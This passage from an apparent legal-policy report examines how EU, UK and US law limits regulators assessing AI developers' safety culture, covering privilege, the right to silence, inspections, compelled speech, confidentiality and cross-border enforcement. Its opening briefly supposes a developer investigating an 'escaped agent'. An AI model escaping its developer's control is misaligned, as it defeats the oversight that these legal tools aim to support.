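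The Commission's procedural rules for model providers contain no equivalent, and an EU clause would not bind an American court anyway. A developer that gave the AI Office its lawyers' report on an escaped agent might therefore have to give the same report to people suing it in California. The exemptions from public-records requests in some state AI laws don't solve this problem, because a plaintiff can demand the report directly from the developer.

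Legal privilege doesn't prevent a regulator from assessing a developer's culture. Minutes of release meetings, test logs and most messages about a launch date have nothing to do with legal advice, and copying in a lawyer does not by itself make them privileged. British supervisors assess banks' culture even though section 413 of the Financial Services and Markets Act lets banks withhold privileged documents.

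The most serious loss to officials from privilege would be the lawyers' notes of an internal investigation, which may be the best record of how staff explained a failure. Officials could interview the same people again, but by then they would have had time to compare accounts. A clause under which sharing the notes with officials did not waive privilege would give the company less reason to withhold them.

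### The right to silence

EU law gives companies a narrow right to refuse to answer. In Solvay, the European Court of Justice (1989) held that the European Commission can't compel answers that "might involve an admission" of an infringement. The company must still provide facts and documents, even if they help prove the case against it. The court ruled the same way that day, for the same reasons, in Orkem, a cartel case about a Commission demand for information.

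The AI Office could therefore ask a developer which employees had wanted to delay a launch and what happened next, but it could not make the developer explain why it had failed to assess the risks properly. An assessor of safety culture doesn't need that explanation. A weak safety culture isn't in itself a breach of the AI Act, so a company that describes one will rarely be admitting an infringement.

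Individuals have stronger protection. Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, had to answer government inspectors' questions about a takeover. Prosecutors later read his answers to a jury over three days, and in 1996 the European Court of Human Rights found that this had made his trial unfair. He complained only about the use of his answers at the trial, and the court did not apply the right to a fair trial to the inspectors' inquiry. The ruling still allowed prosecutors to use documents that existed before the questioning, such as emails.

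*DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), a European Court of Justice case, concerns the penalty for staying silent. Consob, the Italian markets regulator, suspected a man of insider dealing and summoned him to a hearing. He asked several times to postpone it, then attended but declined to answer questions. Consob fined him €50,000 for this, on top of €300,000 for the insider dealing.

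The court held that an authority can't punish an individual for refusing to give answers that might establish their guilt of a crime, or of an administrative offence with a penalty severe enough to count as criminal. This right covers plain facts as well as admissions, and the court refused to apply the narrower Orkem rule to individuals. But the right doesn't excuse someone from attending a hearing or justify delaying tactics.

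#### Silence in bank law

Section 174 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act limits how officials can use compelled answers. An investigator can require an employee to answer, but prosecutors generally can't use her statement against her unless she raises the subject herself. The regulator can't use it to fine her for market abuse either. Prosecutors can, however, use the statement to prove that she lied to the investigator. The regulator can also rely on her answers in ordinary disciplinary proceedings, which could end a senior manager's career.

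Section 44(6) of the German Banking Act lets an individual refuse to answer a question if the answer would expose them or a close relative to prosecution. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment gives individuals, but not companies, a similar right. Prosecutors can overcome an individual's refusal by granting immunity, which prevents them from using the answer, or evidence it leads them to, against the witness.

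The right to silence would rarely stop an official from learning what the tester thought, because her answers would probably not incriminate her. An executive who had signed a false report to a regulator could refuse to discuss it, but the official could still ask the executive's team.

A rule like section 174 would remove much of the executive's reason to refuse and largely meet the European courts' objections.

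### Inspections under the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and this protection covers business premises. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Supreme Court allowed police to inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because it belonged to a "closely regulated" industry. The inspection still had to serve a substantial public interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute authorizing it had to make clear to the owner what to expect and limit the officials' discretion.

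An AI developer would probably fall outside the exception for closely regulated industries. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the exception to hotels and said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. The court struck down a Los Angeles requirement that hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because a hotel could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing a penalty.

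Banks have less protection from warrantless searches than hotels do. In United States v. Chuang (1990), a federal appeals court treated a national bank as part of a closely regulated industry and upheld a warrantless search by examiners. A court would be less likely to treat AI developers this way, because they have no comparable history of regulation.

An AI supervisor would normally need a warrant to inspect a developer that objected, but would not necessarily need to suspect a breach. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), a workplace safety case, the Supreme Court said that an inspector could obtain a warrant by showing that she had selected the business under a general, neutral plan. An annual visit to every frontier developer would therefore be easier to justify than a sudden visit to one company based on an official's hunch.

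The Fourth Amendment would therefore affect how officials conduct an inspection more than what they can inspect. Its effect on board observation is less certain, since none of these cases concerned an official who wanted to sit in on a company's private meetings.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment can protect a company from having to express an opinion. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such content. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that parts of the law were probably unconstitutional because they made companies take positions on controversial subjects.

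A month earlier, in NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the same court had upheld an order blocking another California requirement, which would have made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The attorney general would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court objected to making businesses form and state opinions about such harm.

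A developer could make a similar objection if an official ordered it to write an essay on whether its culture was healthy. The official could more easily defend a demand for existing minutes or a count of the launches that staff had asked to delay, both of which an FTC section 6(b) order could require. American courts have long allowed officials to compel testimony about facts, so these rulings threaten laws that make developers publish their views on catastrophic risk more than they threaten a power to interview the tester.

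Even a demand for facts can violate the First Amendment if officials make it to punish a critic. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A regulator of AI developers with wide discretion might face the same accusation if it opened an inquiry just after a developer criticised the government. A published schedule of examinations would help the regulator rebut that accusation.

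### Confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. They must request only data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The strict necessity requirement gives a company another ground for resisting a very broad request, but not for resisting a request about a single launch.

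The duty of confidentiality gives employees limited protection. Under rules the European Commission adopted in July 2026, a provider that faces a fine can see every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential details removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file without redactions, but they must not share what they read with the company. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from them if disclosure would do too much harm.

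People who voluntarily give the Commission documents for these proceedings are taken to agree to this access. A former tester might hesitate to send in her old messages because she would have to trust her former employer's lawyers to obey the rules against revealing her name.

American bank regulators recently tightened their own precautions. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) says that examiners may review highly sensitive information at the bank instead of transferring it to government systems. The agencies also promise to notify a bank within 72 hours of discovering a material data breach, unless the law prevents it. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) says that the bank's managers first identify what they consider highly sensitive, such as network diagrams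 or detailed results of security tests. Examiners keep their access, so a bank can't use the label to refuse them.

An AI supervisor could copy this arrangement for messages that reveal an unreleased capability. The supervisor would also need to protect the people who speak to officials. *18 USC 1906* makes it a crime for a bank examiner to disclose borrowers' names to unauthorised people, and an AI law could protect the names of employees who criticised a launch in the same way. Such rules would limit where officials read the evidence and whom they tell, but would not stop them from collecting it.

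### Borders

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. But under international law, a government can't enforce its laws in another country without that country's consent. The AI Office can send a written request to a developer in California, require remote access to its model and fine it for refusing, but it can't send inspectors to the developer's headquarters or summon the tester. Article 75a allows inspections only of premises in the EU.

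Under Article 54, a model provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. Some open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The representative must check that the provider has prepared its technical documentation and met its main duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance. The Office can address the representative instead of the provider.

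The representative can be a law firm or a small subsidiary, and may never have met the people who test the model. It gives the AI Office a place to send questions but does not make those people easier to reach. Under an unusual safeguard in Article 54, a representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office why. This could expose a serious problem, but only if the provider had let the representative see it.

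Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code allows federal judges to order people in the United States to give evidence for use in a foreign tribunal. In Intel v. AMD (2004), the Supreme Court held that the European Commission can count as a tribunal when it decides competition cases. The AI Office could use this ruling to seek the tester's testimony if it expected to decide whether her employer had broken the AI Act. But the judge could refuse, and a routine culture assessment probably wouldn't qualify if no such decision was expected.

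#### Agreements between bank supervisors

Bank supervisors obtain information from abroad mainly through agreements with one another. A bank's home supervisor oversees the whole group, while supervisors in other countries oversee its local branches and subsidiaries. Their agreements typically cover sharing information and visiting one another's territory. An official who wanted to question an analyst abroad could ask the local supervisor to arrange or conduct the interview.

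12 USC 3109 allows US bank regulators to share information with a foreign supervisor if doing so is appropriate and doesn't harm US interests. They must first obtain a promise of confidentiality where one is needed. The law also protects information they receive from abroad against compelled disclosure, with some exceptions.

Banks have a strong reason to support this cooperation. BCCI, a bank that had exploited gaps between national supervisors, collapsed in 1991, and Congress then tightened the conditions for foreign banks. The Federal Reserve now generally approves a foreign bank's new office only if the bank's home authority supervises the whole group, so a bank with an uncooperative home supervisor may lose business. The AI Act does not make market access depend on supervision in a developer's home country.

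Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. But the United States has no AI supervisor with a bank examiner's powers, so no one there could routinely question the tester on the AI Office's behalf.

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommends that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. Relying on such assurances would work well for model evaluations, which several countries can already carry out, but Britain could do the same for safety culture only if a foreign regulator assessed it.

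#### American resistance

The US government has made it harder for developers to cooperate with the EU. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs over foreign fines and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The same month, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed several companies for their communications with foreign governments about online content. A developer might therefore worry that Congress would demand to see its answers to the AI Office.

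The dispute escalated in December 2025, when the EU fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US trade representative named European companies that could face retaliation, and the State Department barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the US. The dispute mostly concerned online speech and did not stop AI developers from replying to the AI Office's requests in 2026.

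Export controls could obstruct the AI Office more directly. The US Commerce Department used them in 2026 to make Anthropic disable Fable 5, and it might argue that a developer needs a licence to give a model's weights to evaluators in Brussels. It would have less reason to block meeting minutes or an interview about a release date, because these contain little technology to control.

National borders nearly prevent the AI Office from conducting the interviews that a culture assessment needs. It could invite testers in California to a video call, but they could decline. A US federal or California supervisor could compel them to be interviewed under American law, but would have a similar problem with their colleagues in London.
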